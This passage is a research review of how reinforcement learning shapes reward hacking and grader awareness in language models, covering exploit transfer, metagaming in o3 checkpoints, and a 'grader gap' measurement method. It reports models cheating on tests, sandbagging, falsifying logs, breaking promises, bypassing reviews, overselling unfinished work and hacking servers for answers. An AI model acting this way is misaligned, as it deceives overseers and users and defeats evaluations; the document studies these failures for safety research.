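Both models were then much more likely to attempt exploits on evaluations they hadn't trained on, and they succeeded more often. These evaluations included a chess environment where a model can cheat against a strong opponent, School of Reward Hacks, and ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. In another unfamiliar task, a model could speed up its calculations by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. Cheating on this task rose steadily during training, and the model found a different exploit from the one the designers had in mind.

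Other tests went very differently. One environment resembled the training tasks so closely that Yudelson and Ivanov expected the models to exploit it every time, but they seemed unable to. In a maze task, the model could have found the file that computed its score and seen that it was exploitable, but it seldom looked. When it did, it exploited the file successfully. In a number-guessing task, both models took the highest-scoring action once they found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. In the transcripts, a model often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped, even when it had misjudged what would earn a high score.

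Broad misalignment stayed rare, at around 1 percent on the standard questions used to detect it and close to zero on the six behavioral tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues. The one exception was a test about disrupting a monitoring system, which Kimi K2.5 had also sometimes failed before training.

Khursheed and colleagues found similarly uneven transfer when they trained gpt-oss-20b on some of the same environments. The model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent on ImpossibleBench tasks made from competitive programming problems, but only slightly on those made from software repairs and on School of Reward Hacks. Since transfer differed between the two sets of coding tasks, a divide between coding and everything else doesn't fully explain the unevenness.

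### Why uneven gains suggest a toolkit

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a toolkit of exploits for particular kinds of grader, along with what they call a "light drive" to use them, rather than a general drive to maximize reward. They argue that a general drive should have produced fairly even gains wherever there was a score to game. Instead, the gains were largest where the task resembled training or where it was fairly obvious how the score worked.

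Unevenness alone is weak evidence, because a model with a strong drive would still fail wherever the exploit was too hard for it. It helps to split the rate of cheating into two factors:

rate of exploiting = chance of looking for a weakness × chance of exploiting it after looking

Suppose, with invented figures, that in 5 percent of its attempts at a task a model looks for a weakness to exploit, and that it succeeds in 80 percent of those. It then exploits the task in 4 percent of all attempts. Learning more tricks can raise this only to 5 percent, because the model can't succeed more often than it looks. A drive to score well that made it look in 90 percent of attempts would raise the rate to 72 percent.

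The maze and the number-guessing task are the most informative results because the models could exploit both once they looked, so their failures came from not looking. A model that cared about its score in every setting would have had good reason to find out how the maze calculated that score.

There are other possible reasons the models didn't look. Training slightly penalized length, so even a committed reward-seeker might have learned that long searches aren't worth the penalty. Training may also have taught the models to stop searching early. A group of attempts with identical scores provides no training signal, so once every attempt uses a working exploit, training no longer pushes the model to search for a second one or to learn how to search when the first one fails.

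An experiment with rules and regulations suggests that it matters whether training keeps up this pressure. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models looked for loopholes in systems of rules, and each loophole they found was closed before training continued. On both synthetic and fictional systems it had not seen, the best model trained on realistic historical rules found a share of the loopholes over 15 percentage points higher than models trained directly on those systems. This is good evidence that skill at searching for loopholes can carry over to new systems. It is weaker evidence that a drive to search carries over, since finding loopholes was the task the models were given.

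*Countdown-Code* (2026) infers, contrary to Yudelson and Ivanov, that its models learned a disposition to exploit graders rather than a specific technique. In one environment, the models learned to override the program that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they cheated differently, by writing code that fit only the tests they could see. Between 5 and 40 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits.

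The change of technique rules out the simplest version of the toolkit account, in which a model only repeats the tricks that training rewarded. But writing code to fit visible tests is a familiar shortcut that a model may well know before this training starts. A greater readiness to use shortcuts it already knows would be enough to explain the result. This readiness is close to the light drive that Yudelson and Ivanov describe. The two tasks are also alike in that a program checks a short answer.

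The evidence so far therefore favors something between a list of learned tricks and a general drive to satisfy graders. The models became more likely to cheat and could sometimes invent new exploits, but they seldom investigated an unfamiliar grader. A later measurement of the same two trained models complicates this conclusion for gpt-oss-120b. Højmark and colleagues found that it had become much more responsive to what it believed a grader would reward, while Kimi K2.5 had changed far less.

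### Why did broad misalignment stay near zero?

The absence of broad misalignment doesn't count against a general drive to score well. A model that sought only high scores would have little reason to threaten anyone or give hostile answers unless it expected a grader to reward that. Yudelson and Ivanov say their results are consistent both with models that seek apparent success and with limited transfer to similar tasks. The contrast with Anthropic's results still needs explaining, because the explanation may show when training produces a single trait rather than separate habits.

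| Study | How the model learned about exploits | Variety of exploits | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Prompt or synthetic documents | Three | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Prompt, synthetic documents or both | Three | Inconsistent and mostly low |
| Jose and Stastny | Prompt, in some runs after synthetic documents | A few | Clear increase |
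| Yudelson and Ivanov | Its own exploration | Many | Near zero |

**Variety.** A model with only a few tricks to memorize might come to see itself as a cheater, while a model with many might learn them as separate strategies and never form a single identity around them. The table loosely fits this idea, but Yudelson and Ivanov call the idea somewhat after the fact. They also doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. But the idea concerns the variety of exploits, and Anthropic's models had only three to learn, which weakens this objection.

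Golechha and colleagues predict the opposite. They argue that a few exploits are easy to memorize, but with a large variety the simplest solution is a general mechanism for seeking reward, which is more likely to affect the model's character. Meinke's toy model also predicts that variety can favor a general drive, under the right conditions on transfer. Nobody has tested the opposing predictions in one setup. The UK team also trained gpt-oss-120b, which provides a partial check. With only three exploits described in the prompt, its misalignment barely rose, so for this model at least, variety may not be needed to explain the near-zero result. The comparison isn't clean, because the UK team had trouble getting the model to cheat consistently.

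**Similarity.** Almost all of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments involved software, and their models cheated much more often on software tasks than on others. This helps explain the uneven gains. It explains the lack of misalignment less well, because other researchers have produced broad misalignment by training on code alone. Yudelson and Ivanov also note that cheating increased on the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks, so the cheating their models learned was not limited to situations that look like programming.

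The training was weak in several ways. Kimi K2.5 was harder to train than gpt-oss-120b, and it never found the exploits in one of the main environments. Near the end of its run, gpt-oss-120b began to produce random text in a small share of attempts. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run, but they warn that an underlying problem may have affected earlier versions of the model. They also tried few variations of the training settings.

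Even so, too little training probably doesn't explain the lack of misalignment, since Jose and Stastny saw misalignment after only 24 updates. Their training practically stopped once every attempt succeeded by cheating, so each run covered little more than the transition from honest work to cheating. But a general drive could take much longer to develop, so too little training remains a reasonable explanation for its absence. In the simplified version of the toy model, reward-seeking stayed rare until shortly before it took over.

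**Synthetic documents.** Documents about reward hacking might teach a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. A model that learned to cheat would then take on that character's other traits too. Yudelson and Ivanov used no such documents. But documents aren't necessary for misalignment, because Anthropic also found it when describing the exploits only in the prompt, as did Jose and Stastny.

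Training on documents about reward hacking can make misalignment worse. Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. When questioned, these models approved of reward hacking, even under pressure. After they learned to cheat, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. Golechha and colleagues also found that documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, increased misalignment in two of their four models.

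A broader version of this explanation, that naming the behavior turns a set of tricks into a recognizable trait, remains open. In all three studies that found misalignment, the researchers had told the model about the exploits in some way. In an experiment designed for another purpose, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt partway through training that described reward hacking as terrible and forbade it. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, the models never mentioned the prompt, and misalignment didn't change. This counts somewhat against the idea that naming is enough. But the models had already learned to cheat, and they learned to ignore the prompt, so the result may not show what would have happened if the prompt had been there from the start.

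**Differences between models.** Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models become misaligned when finetuned on examples of insecure code. But finetuning on examples makes a model imitate text someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does. A reader suggested that Claude may have a more consistent character across settings, so that a change in one spreads to the others. Yudelson and Ivanov think this is possible. If so, training that gives a model a stable, well-behaved character could also help bad habits spread.

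Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations, before they rewarded it for cheating. The model still learned to cheat on coding tasks, and continuing to reward it for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating. On School of Reward Hacks, however, it still cheated less than the original model, so in this case character training limited how far the cheating spread.

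### Has anyone varied the number of graders?

None of these experiments varies only the number of grader types. Yudelson and Ivanov's environments differ from the UK team's in their exploits, tasks, training methods and hints, so a difference in the results can't be attributed to the number of grader types alone.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers trained a model to exploit one of three weaknesses (a preference for agreement, a preference for long answers, or visible coding tests), then measured all three kinds of exploitation.

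After learning to cheat on code, the model gave in to users who disagreed with it 58.7 percent of the time, up from 36.2 percent. Learning to please users raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. This transfer is broader than what Yudelson and Ivanov saw, and it occurs between graders that have little in common. A shared inclination to exploit graders might explain it, but so could general damage to the model's good habits.

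When the researchers trained a model on all three weaknesses together, it cheated on code 59.7 percent of the time and gave in to users 68.9 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that experience of exploiting compounds, but the model had already practiced every kind of exploiting it was tested on. The researchers would have had to test it on a fourth weakness to find out whether more varied training makes a model better at satisfying an unfamiliar grader.

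## Do frontier models act on what they believe the grader wants?

The researchers in those experiments wanted their models to cheat, whereas frontier developers try to prevent cheating, so frontier training runs are better evidence of whether models develop an interest in graders unprompted. The best-documented case is OpenAI's o3. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, compared early and late checkpoints (saved snapshots of the model) from o3's capabilities-focused RL, the stage of reinforcement learning on hard tasks that came before any safety training.

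### How o3 came to reason about its graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, describes the change. In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move based on knowledge from outside the game's story. The paper uses the word for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described. In one example, a model with an impossible coding task reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits, and whether they would catch its workaround. Metagaming doesn't require the model to be right about the grader, or to identify whether it is in training, a test or real use.

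o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts, so researchers can count how often it remarks that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves well). It did so in 2 percent of its attempts at such tests early in the period they studied and in 20.6 percent by the end, although its training in this period included no alignment environments. It never made these remarks on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense, however, increased on alignment tests, capability tests and games.

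Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same in Log Falsification, a test in which the model must report readings that exceed a legal limit and may be tempted to change them. Incentives did have an effect in another test. In one version, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in a second version that scoring below it would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose.

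In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints also searched for grading scripts or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, and did so more often late in training than early.

Training strengthened the model's reasoning about graders even though successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments. This reasoning may have helped the model meet legitimate requirements, such as handling unusual inputs that hidden tests might include. It may also have just accompanied good work and been reinforced along with it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that it is broadly useful for getting high reward, but counting the model's remarks about graders can't establish that.

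### What changed after safety training

The released version of o3 had also gone through safety training. How its results differed from the late checkpoint's depended on the test.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task, where the model may falsely claim success | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
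| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging, where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Safety training barely changed the reasoning on the impossible coding task. A model could get through safety training by revising its idea of what earns reward, without adopting the intended motives. But the fact that the reasoning persisted doesn't show how much the released model's actions depend on it.

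The apparent success on Log Falsification may mean that the model learned to report honestly for the intended reasons, or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are working on ways to distinguish these possibilities.

Both metagaming and deliberate underperformance increased on the sandbagging test. The released model seemed partly motivated by what a high score would mean for its deployment or capabilities. Safety training may have caused this, but a comparison of two endpoints can't show which step between them was responsible.

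Any reduction may also be temporary. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, quoted by a reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, observed that reasoning about the reward process increased again when safety-trained models received more capabilities training, but they didn't investigate this in depth.

### A request and a stray note about scoring

Most alignment tests put the model in an invented workplace, which makes it hard to separate the model's interest in the grader from its doubts about whether the scene is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* removes the scene and keeps only a conflict between a user's request and a stray note about scoring, as when o3 was asked for an odd number and returned 4. The researchers measured how often the model followed the note instead of the request.

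To test whether the model followed the note only because it was conspicuous enough to seem meant for use, the researchers renamed the "reward" field. The model was responding to what the field meant, since it followed the note increasingly often during training when they called the field "score" or "grade", but didn't follow it when they called the field "cost" or "loss".

The model could still have taken the note as a clue to what the user wanted, since people who attach a scoring rule usually want a high score. To test this, the researchers added increasingly emphatic statements that following the note would be misaligned and unwanted. The late checkpoint still followed it some of the time, even when they wrote the note in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language that the model had to decode by reasoning alone. The wording of the instructions affected the rates a lot,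 but across the paraphrases the late checkpoint followed the note more often than the early one or the released o3.

Threats of inspection had little effect. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the note even when the prompt indicated a check was almost certain. When the researchers added that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes concluded this was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

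Readers disagreed about what kind of model would behave this way. One argued that it must be close to a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", which cares only about its score on the current attempt. A model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious violation, because it would reveal the model's misalignment and lead developers to correct it. On this view, the environment works as an honesty test, and the result is somewhat reassuring.

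One of the researchers replied that "we can't tell what it is". The model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers really wanted it to follow the note, so it didn't clearly choose to reveal anything. A model with long-term goals might also judge, probably correctly, that failing a toy test wouldn't lead to expensive retraining. Before safety training, it would have had little practice at looking well behaved. The researcher still doubts that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.

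The objection about retraining seems strong. A violation can rule out a hidden goal only if the model expects the violation to have bad consequences, and nobody has measured what o3 expected. Both sides agree that the note influenced the model, but they disagree about why, and therefore about what the model would do if no grader had any power over it.

### Why stating the grader's preference isn't enough

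Højmark and colleagues told o3 checkpoints what the grader preferred on harmless matters of programming style, told them that someone else preferred the opposite, and measured whom they followed. Both the early and the late checkpoints leaned toward the grader, but there was no consistent trend over training. When the stated preferences were in the user's message, the shift toward the grader and against users grew from 56 to 69 percentage points, while the shift toward the grader and against OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the same text was in a system or developer message, the early checkpoint shifted more.

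GPT-5.5, a newer model with safety training, was even less stable. When the grader's preferences were in the user's message, it shifted toward the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons. Adding one line that named the task "subtle_bug", to make the model think about hidden purposes, changed the shifts to −9 and −5 points. In some transcripts, GPT-5.5 identified the grader's preference as a possible trap and chose the other side.

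Højmark and colleagues conclude that a prompt can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how it changes. They argue this partly because the prompts didn't show the increase they expected, which is a weak reason to reject a measurement. The better reason is that a prompt setting graders against users looks like a test, and a model that recognizes a test may answer according to what the testers seem to want. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to any stated preference.

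### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their main method puts the information in the model's memory instead. They use synthetic document finetuning, as Anthropic did to teach its models about exploits, and they apply it twice to make a contrast. One comparison works as follows:

1. Choose a feature of code that has no right answer. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop.
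2. Write documents describing a world in which OpenAI's automated code grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. Finetune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates:

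gap = R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

Here R is the share of programs with feature f. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model uses comprehensions in 80 percent of programs when it believes the grader wants them and users don't, and in 30 percent when it believes users want them and the grader doesn't. Its grader gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both the grader and users might use comprehensions 55 percent of the time in either case, for a gap of zero. A model that follows users would have a negative gap.

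The experiment needs the opposing preference. In early experiments, the documents described only one authority, and every model changed its style by about the same amount whichever authority that was. The models' reasoning showed that they could connect that authority's preference to the one they were trained to please. For example, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an EU rule requiring comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and used comprehensions. A model that cares only about users could also assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Stating that users and the grader want opposite things prevents that inference.

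Højmark and colleagues used four authorities: the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law that they expected to matter little. Each copy trained on about 4,600 documents for each side, with closely matched amounts of text. The documents describe what an authority prefers and never show an AI system complying, so the model can't just imitate an example.

Many of the comparisons use log-odds instead of percentage points. The log-odds of a rate R is ln(R / (1 − R)). In the invented example, 80 percent gives 1.39 and 30 percent gives −0.85, so the gap is 2.23. A rise from 90 to 99 percent is only 9 points, but its log-odds gap is slightly larger, at 2.40. Using log-odds keeps a responsive model from looking unresponsive when a feature is already nearly universal.

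### The grader gap over o3's training

The researchers applied this to four o3 checkpoints. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions, making 144 in all. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations, ten of which set the programming task within a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitor. They scored only the style of the code.

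On average, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Højmark and colleagues put the probability of an increase at over 99.9 percent in each case. The pairs without a grader changed much less, though users probably gained slightly on EU law (98 percent probability). The growth therefore seems mostly specific to graders rather than a general increase in deference to whoever the documents describe.

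The change also varied by task. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about breaking promises. The evidence was inconclusive on a set of more realistic programming exercises, and the gap probably shifted in users' favor on coding tasks with ethical dilemmas.

The most serious alternative explanation is that the model happens to recall only the grader's preference while writing code, and so follows it without weighing it against anyone else's. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents in its reasoning more often than the early one did, even when the reasoning was equally long. In the longest fifth of attempts at the ten dilemma tasks, such mentions rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. Nearly all the mentions on the four original evaluations concerned the grader.

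To check this, the researchers kept only attempts in which the model correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and made no mistakes about either. The growth remained, with a probability of at least 99.7 percent on every pairing with a grader. But the filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten dilemma tasks, so the check rests on a small and unusual sample. The filter also kept attempts in which the model recalled only the grader's preference. Every checkpoint could state the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, so the checkpoints differ in what they recall during a task. That difference may itself be part of reward-seeking, since a model that cares about graders should think of them more readily.

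All of this evidence comes from one training run. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect similar effects elsewhere. Across four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose) by 32 to 170 percent. The study measured exploits, not beliefs about graders, so it supports the broader trend but does not replicate the grader gap.

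### When honesty depends on the grader

A model might follow the grader on programming style only because nothing is at stake, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and leadership demands finishing the task by any means.

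In the test, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool. To get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
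| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

The log-odds here are calculated from the published percentages. In one late transcript, the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would only run unit tests, then made the promise and broke it. A second test, based on Log Falsification, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

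The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so teaching it that graders reward completion hardly changed its behavior. Teaching it that they reward honesty changed its behavior greatly. The simplest explanation is that the model already assumed that finishing the task is what counts, which would be a reasonable conclusion after months of automatically graded tasks. This model could therefore behave very honestly because it expected graders to reward honesty, and an ordinary honesty test might not reveal that reason.

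The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest regardless of who valued it. Finetuning can evidently change more than the intended belief, although a side effect shared by both copies doesn't by itself make them behave differently from each other.

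### Testing the method on known dispositions

To check that their measurement would not find reward-seeking in every model, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples showed the model acting for its authority and presenting this as its own wish. When asked directly what it optimizes for, each version named its intended authority 82 to 99 percent of the time.

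On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each of the three versions was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, favored graders over users by 81 points. On the other three evaluations, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader when the grader and user conflicted. The original gpt-oss-120b leaned toward the grader on all four evaluations, and training it to please users always shifted it toward them, but not always far enough. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for deciding whom a model favors overall.

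These versions can also validate only so much. The researchers made them with a modest amount of imitation training, so their preferences may be more superficial than any that develop over a long reinforcement learning run.

### Can a toolkit and a large grader gap coexist?

Højmark and colleagues also measured the two exploit-trained models that Yudelson and Ivanov described as having a set of exploits but only a weak drive to use them. For gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap suggests a stronger drive.

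| Model | Gap against users | Average gap against all three authorities |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 29 points | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, exploit-trained | 83 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 0 points | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, exploit-trained | 7 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks. The other two features showed the same trend, and the gaps generally grew on the other evaluations too, with exceptions for Kimi. The documents contain no mention of the exploits the models had learned, and no trick for defeating a test suite would make a model prefer comprehensions to for-loops. Højmark and colleagues infer that the models acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders.

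The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps. To satisfy an unfamiliar grader, a model has to find out what the grader rewards, think of this at the right moment, put it ahead of what others want, and be able to do it. The documents supply the information and any competent model can write a for-loop, so the grader gap measures the second and third steps. In the maze and number-guessing tasks, the exploit-trained models failed mainly at the first step.

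Exploit training taught gpt-oss-120b tricks, but it also made the model far more responsive to information about what a code grader rewards, so the toolkit reading needs amending for this model. That reading still fits Kimi K2.5 well, since its gap remained small. Redwood Research, which supplied the models, had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply.

It is less clear whether this responsiveness is a general drive. The documents describe a code grader, and all the evaluations and nearly all of the exploit training involve code. A model could have learned to satisfy whatever checks its programs without learning to satisfy a judge of essays. The original gpt-oss-120b already had a 33-point gap, so exploit training may have amplified an existing tendency.

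Differences in recall also complicate this comparison. After the contrastive training, the exploit-trained gpt-oss-120b could name the grader's preference 98 percent of the time, but in one pairing it could name the users' preference only 71 percent of the time, so some of its apparent disregard for users may be forgetting. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about users, its recall of the users' preference rose to 99 percent. They infer that the model learns the users' preference but gives it less weight when a grader's preference competes with it.

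In 23 of 96 answers to simple questions about the documents, that retrained model also stated no preference, typically because it tried to search a code repository or the web, neither of which was available. The researchers interpret this as the model's habit of searching for information about graders, appearing even where there is none to find. It could equally be a learned routine, as one would expect from a toolkit.

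### What an instilled belief can show

A large grader gap is good evidence that information about the grader causes a model to act differently, even when the task doesn't refer to grading. Written reasoning can't establish this, because it may include a grader that has no effect on the model's behavior or leave out one that does.

A small gap is harder to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's belief or the model may not have thought of them. On the promise-breaking task, for example, Kimi K2.5 mentioned the documents about error handling in only about 1 percent of attempts, and the documents didn't change its style of error handling. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

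Jose and Stastny's results are a reason for caution about instilled beliefs generally. Their document-trained models approved of reward hacking when questioned, but still became more misaligned once they learned to do it. A belief can thus shape a model's answers without having the effects one would expect from a sincere conviction. Højmark and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring behavior on unrelated tasks instead of asking the model what it believes.

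A model might also realize that someone had planted the belief. The researchers scanned about 80,000 attempts for signs of suspicion, reviewed the flagged cases, and found one in which a model considered that the information might be fake. The scan could detect only doubts the model wrote down, and future models may be harder to fool.

Noise seems to be a smaller concern. Five repetitions of one experiment on a smaller model gave rates that differed by at most 6 points, far less than the largest gaps. But the repetitions shared more than 80 percent of their documents, so fully independent ones would probably vary more.

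Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not establish a model's motive, because a model that values approval and one that wants to avoid modification could have the same gap. A preference for the grader's style of quotation marks also doesn't show whether a model would tamper with the grader if it could.

### Signs of grader awareness in newer models

No one has published a grader gap for the newest frontier models, but developers have looked for related signs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the reports that Højmark and colleagues review, describes early training snapshots that speculated about what a hypothetical grader probably checked and adjusted their output to suit. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written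 reasoning mentioned grading.

Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Claude Fable 5 that is closer to a causal test. According to their summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, linear probes (simple classifiers applied to internal activity) showed that the model represents easily exploited environments differently from robust ones. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

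The fall in reward suggests that the model was using the representation to score well. It may have used it to exploit graders or to understand legitimate requirements. Altering a model's activity can also impair it in general ways, which could also lower reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore describe the Anthropic findings as results about grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

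Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". We would expect a model to give up some of its score this way if it were concerned with how its work would look to any overseer, but not if it were simply trying to maximize the grader's score.

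METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, saw a model investigate its grader. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Højmark and colleagues report, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. This is much like the experiment with the camera and the piece of paper, in which an agent acts partly to learn what determines its reward. The exploit-trained models usually skipped this step. METR also detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. A high rate of cheating could still come from knowing many exploits, but probing a hidden test suite requires the model to treat that particular grader as something it needs to learn about.

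## Why do the same models rarely chase scores in ordinary use?

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests at a record rate, but some people who use the model almost every day say they never see it cheat. One of them is nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models. In August 2026, nostalgebraist tried to reconcile this experience with news that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. If Sol treated tasks in general the way it treated METR's tests, nostalgebraist argued, the model would be nearly useless, because it would keep looking for answer keys that don't exist.

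### How rare is it?

Many of nostalgebraist's conversations with Sol are about software design, where it is hard to say what cheating would mean. But Sol also behaves well on coding tasks that have tests. It is so reluctant to change existing tests without permission that nostalgebraist often has to push it to delete obsolete ones. It has other faults, such as not mentioning flaws in its own work that it has probably noticed.

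Ryan Greenblatt describes a very different experience in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and cheated. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. In its summary, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

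Greenblatt warns that this usage is unusual because the tasks are often very hard or difficult to check, and the agents work alone for long periods. Greenblatt expects fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on typical software.

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organization, looked for similar behavior in 8,600 real coding sessions. They had one model judge the sessions against a detailed rubric and a second model argue against every case the first rated severe. In the public part of the data, 1.8 percent of sessions contained severe overselling, such as an agent reporting that tests had passed when it never ran them. Severe monitor evasion, in which an agent seriously weakens or bypasses a review without permission, appeared in 1.9 percent of sessions.

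One person's experience is a poor guide to rates this low. If every session carried a 1.8 percent risk of severe overselling, someone who ran 50 sessions would still have a 40 percent chance of seeing none. In practice, the risk varies between users. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that agents could break. The rates also leave out milder cases and laziness. The researchers chose not to measure laziness because it is hard to prove that an agent neglected something.

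Neither rate measures score-chasing directly. Agents that skipped a review often reasoned that the change was small and the review impractical, which sounds more like impatience than concern for a grader. This makes the three accounts easier to reconcile. Blatant cheating seems uncommon when a person sets ordinary coding tasks and follows the work. Misleading reports of success are more widespread, and they get worse on tasks that are hard to do or check.

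### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

According to nostalgebraist, training can produce two kinds of behavior. One is a reflex, which persists even when the context shows that it is pointless. The other is flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to the context because the model chooses whatever seems likely to achieve the result it is working toward.

nostalgebraist's main example of a reflex is Claude Fable 5's stock phrases. Many people suspect that a language model used as a judge rewarded these phrases during training, presumably because someone thought users would like them. When a user tells Fable that the phrases are annoying, it agrees and accurately explains why they don't work on that reader, but it has great difficulty stopping. A model trying to please the user, or even to please a judge that rewarded user satisfaction, would drop them.

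Hacking could be a reflex too. If every sandbox used in training had the same weakness, a model might learn to run one command at the start of each session and keep running it on computers where it does nothing. Such a model could not have broken into Hugging Face, because that required trying an attack, learning from its failure and choosing another.

The kind of behavior that training produces may depend on the graders. Suppose, with invented figures, that one judge scores every task and adds 0.1 to any answer with a confident summary. A policy that always writes such a summary always gets the 0.1, so it gains nothing by thinking about the judge. Now suppose that there are ten equally common kinds of checker, each with a different weakness worth 0.1. A policy that always uses the same trick succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and gains 0.01 on average. A policy that works out which weakness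 is present can gain 0.1 on every task. A policy could also memorize ten tricks and a cue for each, which would be a toolkit of exploits.

One reader of nostalgebraist's post doubted that judges are so easy to satisfy. Most judges presumably respond to the substance of an answer as well as its style, so a model could score even higher by writing text that manipulates the judge into giving full marks. The reader knew of no reports of models trying this, and asked why models that find inventive ways to attack test environments wouldn't also attack judges. Perhaps these attacks are too difficult, or perhaps training with judges hasn't taught models to pursue scores flexibly, but the discussion didn't settle the question.

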